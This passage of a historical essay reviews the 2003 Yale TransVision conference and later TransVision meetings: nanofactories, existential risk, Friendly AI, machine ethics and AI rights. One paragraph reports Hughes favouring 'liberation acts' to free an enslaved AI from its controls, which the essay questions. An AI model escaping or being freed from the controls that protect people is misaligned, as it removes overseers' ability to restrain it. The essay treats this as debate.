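Gubrud's point is weaker against people who would be content with successors. Parents care about their children's future without believing they will become their children. A transhumanist could hope for posthuman descendants in the same way, without making any claim about identity. In the abstract, Gubrud calls this irrational and immoral but gives no separate argument for this.

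According to Baard, people at the conference argued that posthuman descendants may be the only way for anything of humanity to survive, because the earth will not last for ever and humans are too delicate to travel between the stars. Even if this is true, the threats Baard mentions are remote, with climate change that might break civilisation in thousands of years and cosmic catastrophes later. The argument gives people a reason to want posthumans eventually, but little reason to hurry and none to let posthumans displace existing humans.

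### Nanotechnology and the threats discussed at the seminar

Mike Treder, who had co-founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in 2002, worried about how quickly molecular manufacturing, in which machines would build products molecule by molecule, might develop. Engineers would first need an assembler, the basic device for doing this, and could then use it to build a desktop "nanofactory" able to make almost anything in a few hours. Treder's group thought the time between the first assembler and the first nanofactory might be "measured in weeks", because engineers would already have the blueprint, though most people expected each step to be slow.

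Nanofactories could then make more nanofactories. Treder imagined billions of them, and he thought the change could be sudden because their number could keep doubling. One factory would become about a billion after 30 doublings. At 12 hours per doubling, that would take 15 days, provided the factories had enough power and raw materials.

The weak point in the estimate is the blueprint, because nobody had an assembler in 2003 and so nobody could test a design for a factory built with one. Correcting the design might take far longer than building the factory. The "thorough, conscientious preparation" Treder wanted would be worth having even if the last step took ten years, but the abstract does not say what people should do to prepare.

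Yudkowsky saw a different danger in the same technology. In the spring of 2003, the Foresight Institute billed him as a speaker who had identified a major risk from nanotechnology's "expected sudden jump in computing power". The announcement does not explain the risk, but he probably thought that very cheap computing would make it easier to build a powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it Friendly. The next year, his institute's website had an article on why faster computers were no help to Friendly AI research.

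At the Thursday seminar, Nick Bostrom listed several possible threats from enhancement technologies, according to Elliott, who names only three, to comic effect: evolution into oblivion, "simulation shutdown" and invasion by extraterrestrials. Bostrom's weekend talk was about dignity, and its abstract mentions only in passing that humanity must avoid "a species-destroying catastrophe".

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) covers all three among about twenty ways in which humanity might die out or permanently lose its potential. "Evolution into oblivion" matches his concern that competition might gradually favour beings without the qualities that people value. "Simulation shutdown" is the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation and that whoever runs it will turn it off. Bostrom ranked this third among the sudden disasters, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology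 and nuclear war, and just ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence. He included an attack by aliens but thought it very unlikely to happen any time soon.

Elliott therefore did not invent the odd items or exaggerate the importance of one of them. But readers of his article would not guess that the published list also included engineered diseases and nuclear war. He also describes the dangers as "posed by" enhancement technologies, which is not true of aliens or the owners of a simulation. Bostrom was presumably listing threats to humanity in general, and either he introduced them loosely or Elliott misunderstood the heading.

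Elliott, who attended the seminar, added that this was the only time the dangers of enhancement got significant attention there. Nobody has contradicted him, but his remark does not cover the rest of the conference. The weekend programme included talks by Treder on the disruption from nanofactories and by Anissimov on the consequences of greater intelligence. On Friday, according to Reason, Annas cited Hans Moravec's view that people or machines made too powerful would endanger humanity, and that others would have to outlaw or exile them.

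### Hanson's market in terrorist attacks

Robin Hanson's talk, also at the seminar, was about predicting dangers. He had been working on a project for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, to forecast terrorist strikes, coups and assassinations with a market. Traders would bet on such events on a government website.

The idea is that prices can reveal what people know. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if a particular government falls by the end of the year. If it sells for 10 cents, the price implies a chance of roughly 10 per cent. Someone with good reason to think the chance is higher can profit by buying, which raises the price and lets others see that the risk may be higher. The Pentagon would then have a forecast that drew on the knowledge of people it had no contact with.

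A few weeks later the project was in the news, and members of Congress denounced it as "betting on death". The Pentagon dropped it, and John Poindexter, who headed the programme it belonged to, resigned. Bostrom told Elliott that the critics had shown "smug moral condemnation fortified by complete ignorance of the issue", and Hughes called the uproar "nonsense".

Bostrom's reply overlooks that a person can understand how the market works and still object to a government paying people who correctly predict a murder. A practical objection is that somebody planning an assassination could buy the contract first. But the sums might be too small to tempt anyone, and even one useful warning could save many lives. Most of the case for the market depends on how well it would have predicted attacks, and neither Bostrom nor Elliott gave any evidence about that.

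### Machines that must act morally

Wendell Wallach argued in his abstract that software and robots were beginning to act without supervision, so engineers would need to build artificial moral agents, machines that can make moral decisions. His talk had little to do with the end of the world, and he also thought that building these machines would teach people something about their own ethics. Such a machine need not be cleverer than a person. A program that decides whether to release someone's medical records, for example, already affects people's rights.

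Wallach published a fuller version of the argument in *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges* (2008), which repeats the opening of the Yale abstract almost word for word and then distinguishes two stages of machine morality. In "operational morality", a term he had introduced in a 2003 paper, a machine works in such a limited setting that its designers can foresee every choice and program a suitable response. Once the machine has so much freedom that its designers can no longer do this, it needs "functional morality", the ability to assess a moral problem for itself.

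Wallach describes two ways to build that ability. In the top-down approach, engineers choose an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, and program the machine to apply it. They have to decide whose theory to use, and the machine has to calculate consequences that may have no obvious end. In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns from experience, perhaps with rewards for good behaviour, or engineers let many programs compete and keep those that behave best. This avoids writing morality down in advance, but learning and evolution are slow, and the engineers still need a way to tell which behaviour is good. Wallach expected to need a mixture of both, and thought that some machines might also need emotions or social skills.

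Wallach's approach had something in common with Friendly AI. Both he and the Singularity Institute used the failures of Asimov's laws to show that simple rules were not enough. Near the end of the 2008 article, he also says that advanced machines would need values they could not override, as part of something like a virtuous character. But he thought the dangers of superhuman machines were well in the future, while Yudkowsky's institute focused almost entirely on them. Allen, who became Wallach's co-author, was openly sceptical about the Singularity.

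In a book on the subject, *Moral machines*, Wallach and Allen (2009) called existing software "ethically blind" because it makes decisions without explicit moral reasoning. Allen and his colleagues had coined the term "artificial moral agents" in 2000, and Wallach was already using it in his 2003 abstract, so the Yale conference should not be credited with their partnership. According to his biography on the April list, Wallach was also writing a book on robot morals. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen recalled starting with the technical question of whether a computer could apply Kant's or Bentham's ethics, and recruiting an ethicist, Gary Varner, to help him with an article. Wallach dated his own part in building the field to about the end of 2004. In a December 2006 lecture, Wallach (2007) said he had been working on it for two years and called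 it "machine morality", mainly because he liked the alliteration.

### Machines that may deserve rights

David Calverley, a lawyer with more than 25 years in private practice, was to speak on AI as a legal entity. He wrote in his abstract that AI would strain the law's concept of rights even before AI existed, and he offered to "set out a framework" for the debate. He did not say in the abstract whether a machine should have rights.

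Hughes was less cautious. If a fully developed AI were enslaved, he told Baard, "that would call for liberation acts". He ruled out breaking into laboratories but otherwise favoured "whatever we can do". This follows from his view that any self-aware being has rights, but it conflicts with the worry about machines more capable than people. The controls on a dangerous machine protect everybody else, and removing them because it deserves freedom might be disastrous. Friendly AI offered a possible solution, since a machine that wanted to help people would not need to be held captive. But someone would still have chosen what it wanted, and Hughes's remark leaves open whether that would count as enslaving it.

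The law professor Lawrence Solum had already discussed the comparison with slavery in an early article, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against legal personhood for AI. Solum felt the comparison's force but finally rejected it. Slaves were human beings whose capacity to suffer was obvious to anyone who cared to look, whereas people disagree about whether there is anyone in a machine to suffer.

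Baard's other interviewees approached that question in different ways. Natasha Vita-More thought that denying rights to a being with more machine parts than living cells would be "racist" towards people with artificial limbs. A person with an artificial leg, however, has rights because of a mind that was there before the leg. Her argument therefore works for a person who replaces one part after another, but it does not show that a machine built from scratch has such a mind. Cynthia Breazeal, who built sociable robots at MIT, worried that people might give rights to beings that were not ready for them. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected the problem to fade, because by the time machines could argue convincingly for themselves, there would be no clear line between them and humans.

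Stuart Hameroff's talk bears on the same problem, although his abstract does not mention rights. He believed that consciousness depends on quantum computations inside neurons, and that certain kinds of quantum computer might therefore be conscious. If he was right, an AI on an ordinary computer could be as intelligent as a person and still feel nothing, so there would be no conscious being for Hughes to liberate. Most of the other speakers on AI seem to have assumed that the right program would be enough to make a computer conscious.

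Calverley kept working on the subject and eventually took a position. *Imagining a non-biological machine as a legal person* (Calverley, 2008) appeared in the same volume of *AI & Society* as Wallach's article. He based it mainly on papers for two symposia, one on machine consciousness and a 2005 one on machine ethics. He first distinguishes a human from a legal person. A corporation can own property and be sued, so the law does not require a person to be alive. He then asks whether a machine could have intentions and act autonomously, in the everyday sense people use to explain one another's behaviour. In his master's thesis, *Analytic Functionalism as a Foundation for the Contention that a Non-Biological Machine...*, Calverley (2011) concluded that if a designer could show that a machine had certain specified characteristics, there would be "no principled reason" to deny that it could be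 a legal person.

The example of corporations shows that the law could treat a machine as a person, but it helps little in deciding whether the law should. Legislatures gave corporations legal personality because it was useful to human beings, and nobody thinks a company is wronged when its owners dissolve it. A machine could be given the same status for the benefit of its manufacturer, who might prefer that people sue the machine instead. Hughes wanted rights for the machine's own sake, which would require it to have interests of its own.

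## What later TransVisions took over from Yale: the record from 2004 on

George Dvorsky organised the next conference, at the University of Toronto in August 2004. *Transhumanism Evolves in Silence* (Dvorsky, 2004) described Yale as a turning point, saying that its organisers had "forced the issue onto wary academics" and that bioethicists around the world had regularly discussed transhumanism ever since. But Dvorsky had been on the Yale programme himself, and bioethicists had other reasons to take up the subject. Six months before Yale, Hughes had reported that the *New York Times* had reviewed Leon Kass's new book on biotechnology and dignity, and that a conference would follow up a National Science Foundation report on improving human performance.

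The narrower claim that Yale set the pattern for the WTA's later conferences is easier to check. The table compares Yale with the next four. A question mark means that no known announcement or report settles the point. Caracas has several because most of the evidence about it is advance publicity.

| Feature | Yale 2003 | Toronto 2004 | Caracas 2005 | Helsinki 2006 | Chicago 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
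| University venue | Yes | Yes | ? | Yes | No |
| Named theme | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open call for talks | Yes | Yes | Yes | ? | ? |
| Published abstracts | Yes | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Opponents on the platform | Yes | None reported | ? | ? | ? |
| Formal public debate | Yes | None reported | ? | ? | ? |
| Award | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | Yes |
| Attached seminar or special day | Yes | Yes | ? | ? | ? |
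| Local chapter organising | None known | Yes | Probably | Yes | ? |

### What recurred after Yale

Toronto's theme was "Art and Life in the Posthuman Era", and Caracas's, according to Dvorsky, was "Transhuman Technologies for the Developing World". The theme of TransVision 2006 in Helsinki, "Emerging Technologies of Human Enhancement", was the closest to Yale's subject. Bioethics was still present between Yale and Helsinki, since Bostrom was the invited closing speaker at Caracas, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Transhumanism and Bioethics* (2015).

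The 2007 conference in Chicago was a different kind of event, with celebrity speakers and much higher fees. BioSpace's *Ninth Annual International TransVision 2007 Conference Kicks off in Chicago* (2007) gives its theme as "Transhumanity Saving Humanity" and its venues as the Fairmont Hotel and the Field Museum of Natural History. Vita-More's *TransVision 2007* (2007) passes on a media advisory that lists two actors, William Shatner and Ed Begley Jr., first among the keynote speakers. Early registration cost $575, more than four times the full rate at Yale, and the awards dinner cost another $125. CBC Network's *Who Has the Words of Eternal Life* (2007) describes the celebrities as part of the WTA's attempts "to go more mainstream". CBC Network was a critic of the movement, but the order of names in the advisory supports its reading.

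The WTA also continued to give awards. In Toronto it gave Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge researcher on ageing, its H.G. Wells Award for the year's most significant contribution to transhumanism. De Grey told Dvorsky that accepting felt odd because he had been wary of calling himself a transhumanist. Ray Kurzweil was to receive the same award in Chicago. The student prize first planned for Yale also had a winner in 2004.

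Later conferences seem to have had no equivalent of the debate between Annas and Stock. Besides Dvorsky, three reporters described the Toronto conference at some length, and none mentioned an opponent of enhancement among the speakers. The closest to one was probably Dale Carrico. Amor Mundi's *Vulgar Biocentrism Among the Technophiles* (2004) announced his talk on how "radical technophiles" use biological figures of speech in their arguments. But Carrico was not really an outsider, since he wrote a column for Betterhumans, the online magazine that Dvorsky helped to edit.

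People in Toronto did argue, mostly about what to enhance. The philosopher Mark Walker proposed using genetic technology to make children more honest and caring. Shannon Larratt, who ran the body modification website BME, objected that selfish and aggressive people had often been responsible for progress. Larratt's *TransVision 2004 Coverage PART ONE* also records a neurologist's objection that the ability to lie is closely linked to the ability to consider variations on an idea, so removing one might damage the other. Another listener thought the proposal would take away a child's free will. Bailey (2004) replied in *The Transhumans Are Coming!* that a child gets no extra free will from having its genes assigned at random. This answers the point about free will, but a child might still complain that its parents had chosen its character for their own convenience. Larratt thought transhumanists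 were much quicker to criticise outsiders than one another.

Toronto's special day came closer to Yale's aim of talking to sceptics. On 5 August 2004, the day before the main conference, the WTA held a meeting called "Transhumanism, Faith and Hope" at the university's Trinity College. It grew out of a conversation in Oxford in 2003, when a group attending seminars on Christianity and science invited Bostrom to explain transhumanism. Campbell and Walker (2005), in *Religion and Transhumanism*, thought most of the day went well, but called part of the closing discussion "painfully embarrassing" because several transhumanists had begun to discuss how to manipulate religious people out of their ignorance and recruit them. Some speakers later published revised versions of their talks in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.

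### What the European meetings already had

The early TransVisions were more substantial than Anders Sandberg suggested. Sandberg, who had attended every one, told Dvorsky he could remember when the conference was just some friends talking in a hotel. The London meeting in 2000 was held at City University, and the programme Bostrom circulated included a panel debate and an optional Friday excursion to a cryonics facility in Eastbourne. In *Transvision 2001*, the German Transhumanist Association (De:Trans) invited anyone interested to offer a talk at that year's Berlin meeting. Prengel (2001) then published the programme with abstracts in *Transvision 2001, June 22-24, Berlin*, two years before Hughes did the same for Yale.

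Transhumanists had also heard criticism at their own events. At a former prison in Stockholm in 1999, Alexander Bard, the pop star who later appeared on the London programme, suggested that transhumanism might do better as a social network than as a philosophy, according to *Transhumanists go to jail!* (Sandberg, 1999). Unlike Annas, however, Bard was not trying to stop anyone from using technology.

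The idea of an award also predated the Yale conference. In *WTA Update 4*, Bostrom (1999) advertised £5,000 for the best paper in the association's journal that year, provided that any was good enough. The Yale prize was much smaller, but the WTA tied it to the conference.

Local groups had organised TransVisions from the start, but Hughes ran the Yale conference for the WTA, with a university working group as co-sponsor. Local groups again organised the conferences in Toronto and Helsinki. The Helsinki committee included more than a dozen members of the Finnish Transhumanist Association.

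The named theme, the conference award, the introductory seminar and the debate with a serious opponent can therefore be credited to the Yale conference. The theme and the award clearly lasted. The debate was the most unusual part of the conference, and there is no evidence that anyone repeated it. A university venue, a call for talks and published abstracts would be weak evidence of Yale's influence even if every later conference had them.

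### The organisers from Toronto and Caracas

The speakers are better evidence of continuity. Hughes had listed Dvorsky, Simon Smith and José Cordeiro as speakers at Yale. Dvorsky was to speak on designer babies, and Smith, the founder of Betterhumans, was to argue that transhumanism could become "the Next Big Thing". Cordeiro, a Venezuelan engineer and economist, complained in his abstract that the average European cow received more in subsidies than an African farmer earned, and said any account of the future needed a view from the developing world.

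Dvorsky chaired the Toronto conference, with Smith's help. Cordeiro hosted the next year's conference in Caracas, which had a theme close to that of his Yale abstract. By March 2005 his team had confirmed participants from 21 countries, according to Fight Aging!'s *Reminder, TransVision 2005 Registration* (2005). In its advertising, the team predicted the greatest international gathering of transhumanists in history. Cordeiro then joined the six-member international committee for Helsinki, along with Bostrom, Hughes and de Grey, who had also been on the Yale list.

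These people were already in the movement before Yale, though. Dvorsky and Smith had started the Toronto Transhumanist Association in 2002, according to NOW Toronto's *No death, please, I'm bionic*. Its leaders met Hughes that November, and when Kass lectured in Toronto a few days later, they greeted him with a press release headed "Bush Bioethicist Thinks Canadians Should Die". Cordeiro was already trying to set up a Venezuelan chapter. In a travel report published in December 2002, Hughes remarked that most transhumanists knew one another only online and wrote, "We need more physical bridges." Yale was probably useful to them as a place to meet in person and as a model for running a larger conference.

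Yale did not give the later TransVisions a larger audience. Toronto had about 125 registrants, some 20 of them journalists, and about 50 more people came only for the performance artist Stelarc and Steve Mann, the wearable-computer inventor who had dropped off the Yale programme. Estimates for Yale were 130 to 160. Dvorsky blamed the public for the turnout, since Smith had publicised the event and the *Toronto Star* had run an article. Larratt called it "utterly unpromoted" and complained that the website did not say which building it was in. Larratt was wrong about the publicity, but a missing address would have made it harder for people who saw the article to attend.

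### Artificial intelligence and existential risk by 2007

Before Yale, Bostrom had been scheduled to speak on the ethics of machine intelligence in London and to classify existential risks in Berlin, so neither subject was new to the series. He chose human dignity for Yale. Any growth in attention to the two subjects by 2007 should therefore be measured from the European meetings as well as from Yale.

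The Singularity Institute was a sponsor of the Toronto conference, and Emerson promised that some of its members would attend or speak. But neither Bailey's report nor Larratt's much longer account describes a talk about dangerous AI. Larratt did hear two speakers on uploading, one of whom asked whether moving a mind into a computer would kill it. The most conspicuous AI at the conference was a chatbot that answered the audience's questions through a giant projection of Stelarc's head.

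In Chicago, AI was one of seven topics announced for the second day, listed after the environment, global warming, sustainable housing and alternative energy. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky was a confirmed speaker, but the advisory named nobody as a representative of the Singularity Institute. According to *Anders Sandberg wants to emulate your brain* (2007), a post on Dvorsky's blog, Sandberg argued that scientists needed a strategic plan for whole brain emulation, another name for uploading. He had been due to speak on uploading in London seven years earlier.

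Existential risk had become a more prominent topic. Philippe van Nedervelde, who had been promoting a business incubator for transhumanist start-ups on the London programme, now spoke for the Lifeboat Foundation, which aims to protect humanity from such risks. According to Cannon's (2007) notes on the talk, *TransVision Thursday Afternoon Session 2*, he listed dangers including asteroids, gamma-ray bursts, a stray black hole, hostile aliens, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Near the end of the list came AI going wrong, followed by nanotechnological weapons, his main concern. He thought these weapons would make existing weapons of mass destruction look trivial and would let a single person cause enormous damage.

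His remedies included monitoring people's mental health and behaviour, starting in education. Looking for dangerous people early makes some sense if one angry person really could kill millions, because punishing him afterwards would be useless. But so few people want to commit mass murder that even an accurate test would mostly pick out harmless people. The proposal was also an odd one for this audience. Wrye Sententia had been on the Yale programme to defend "cognitive liberty", and Mann had told the Toronto audience that people under surveillance should turn their own cameras on the watchers.

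Cannon's brief notes cover single sessions, so they cannot show what share of the conference dealt with these subjects. They do show that a speaker on human extinction could still treat AI as one item among many. People who cared mainly about AI could go elsewhere, such as to John Smart's 2003 conference at Stanford.

### The series and its institutions after Chicago

After Yale, TransVision stayed in North America for one more meeting, in Toronto. It then went to Caracas and Helsinki before returning for the Chicago meeting, which the organisers described as only the second in the United States. Later editions were mostly held in Europe. In November 2017 representatives of the major European transhumanist associations met in Brussels, as David Wood, a British futurist, announced on his blog. They planned a day of reports on the state of the movement, a day of working groups and a day of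 conclusions. This programme was closer to that of the Berlin meeting, where the organisers had scheduled reports from each participating country, than to Yale's.

The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank on the social effects of new technology, took over some of the Yale conference's academic purpose. Bostrom and Hughes founded it in 2004, with Hughes as executive director. It became the publisher of the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, and in May 2006 it held a conference on human enhancement and human rights at Stanford Law School. In December 2013 it co-hosted a conference at Yale on whether some animals should count as legal persons. Both meetings were closer to the 2003 Yale programme than the Chicago TransVision was. The WTA may have felt freer to seek a popular audience because the institute was handling academic work, although neither founder is known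 to have given that as a reason.

The WTA changed its name to Humanity+ in 2008, dropping the word "transhumanist". The change suited its efforts to widen its appeal, for which it had just hired William Shatner, the actor who played Captain Kirk. Wood, who first spoke at a TransVision in Helsinki, later joined the Humanity+ board.

Humanity+ no longer seems to run TransVision by itself. Its *Conferences, Summits, Roundtables, Publications* page describes its recent part in the Madrid and Paris meetings as a "collaboration". According to The Millennium Project's *TransVision Madrid 2024* (2024), the Spanish Transhumanist Association organised the Madrid conference announced for October 2024, and Cordeiro was still closely involved. The Humanity+ page is a poor guide to the organisation's current activity, because in May 2026 it still advertised a plan for a 2024 summit on AI and "Existential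 Opportunity".

By November 2026 Humanity+ called itself an educational organisation and named AI first among its subjects, ahead of healthy longevity. Humanity+'s *Elevating the Human Condition* lists TransVision conferences, the organisation's own summits, and an AI advisory board that disputes "both Doomsday predictions and Utopian assumptions".
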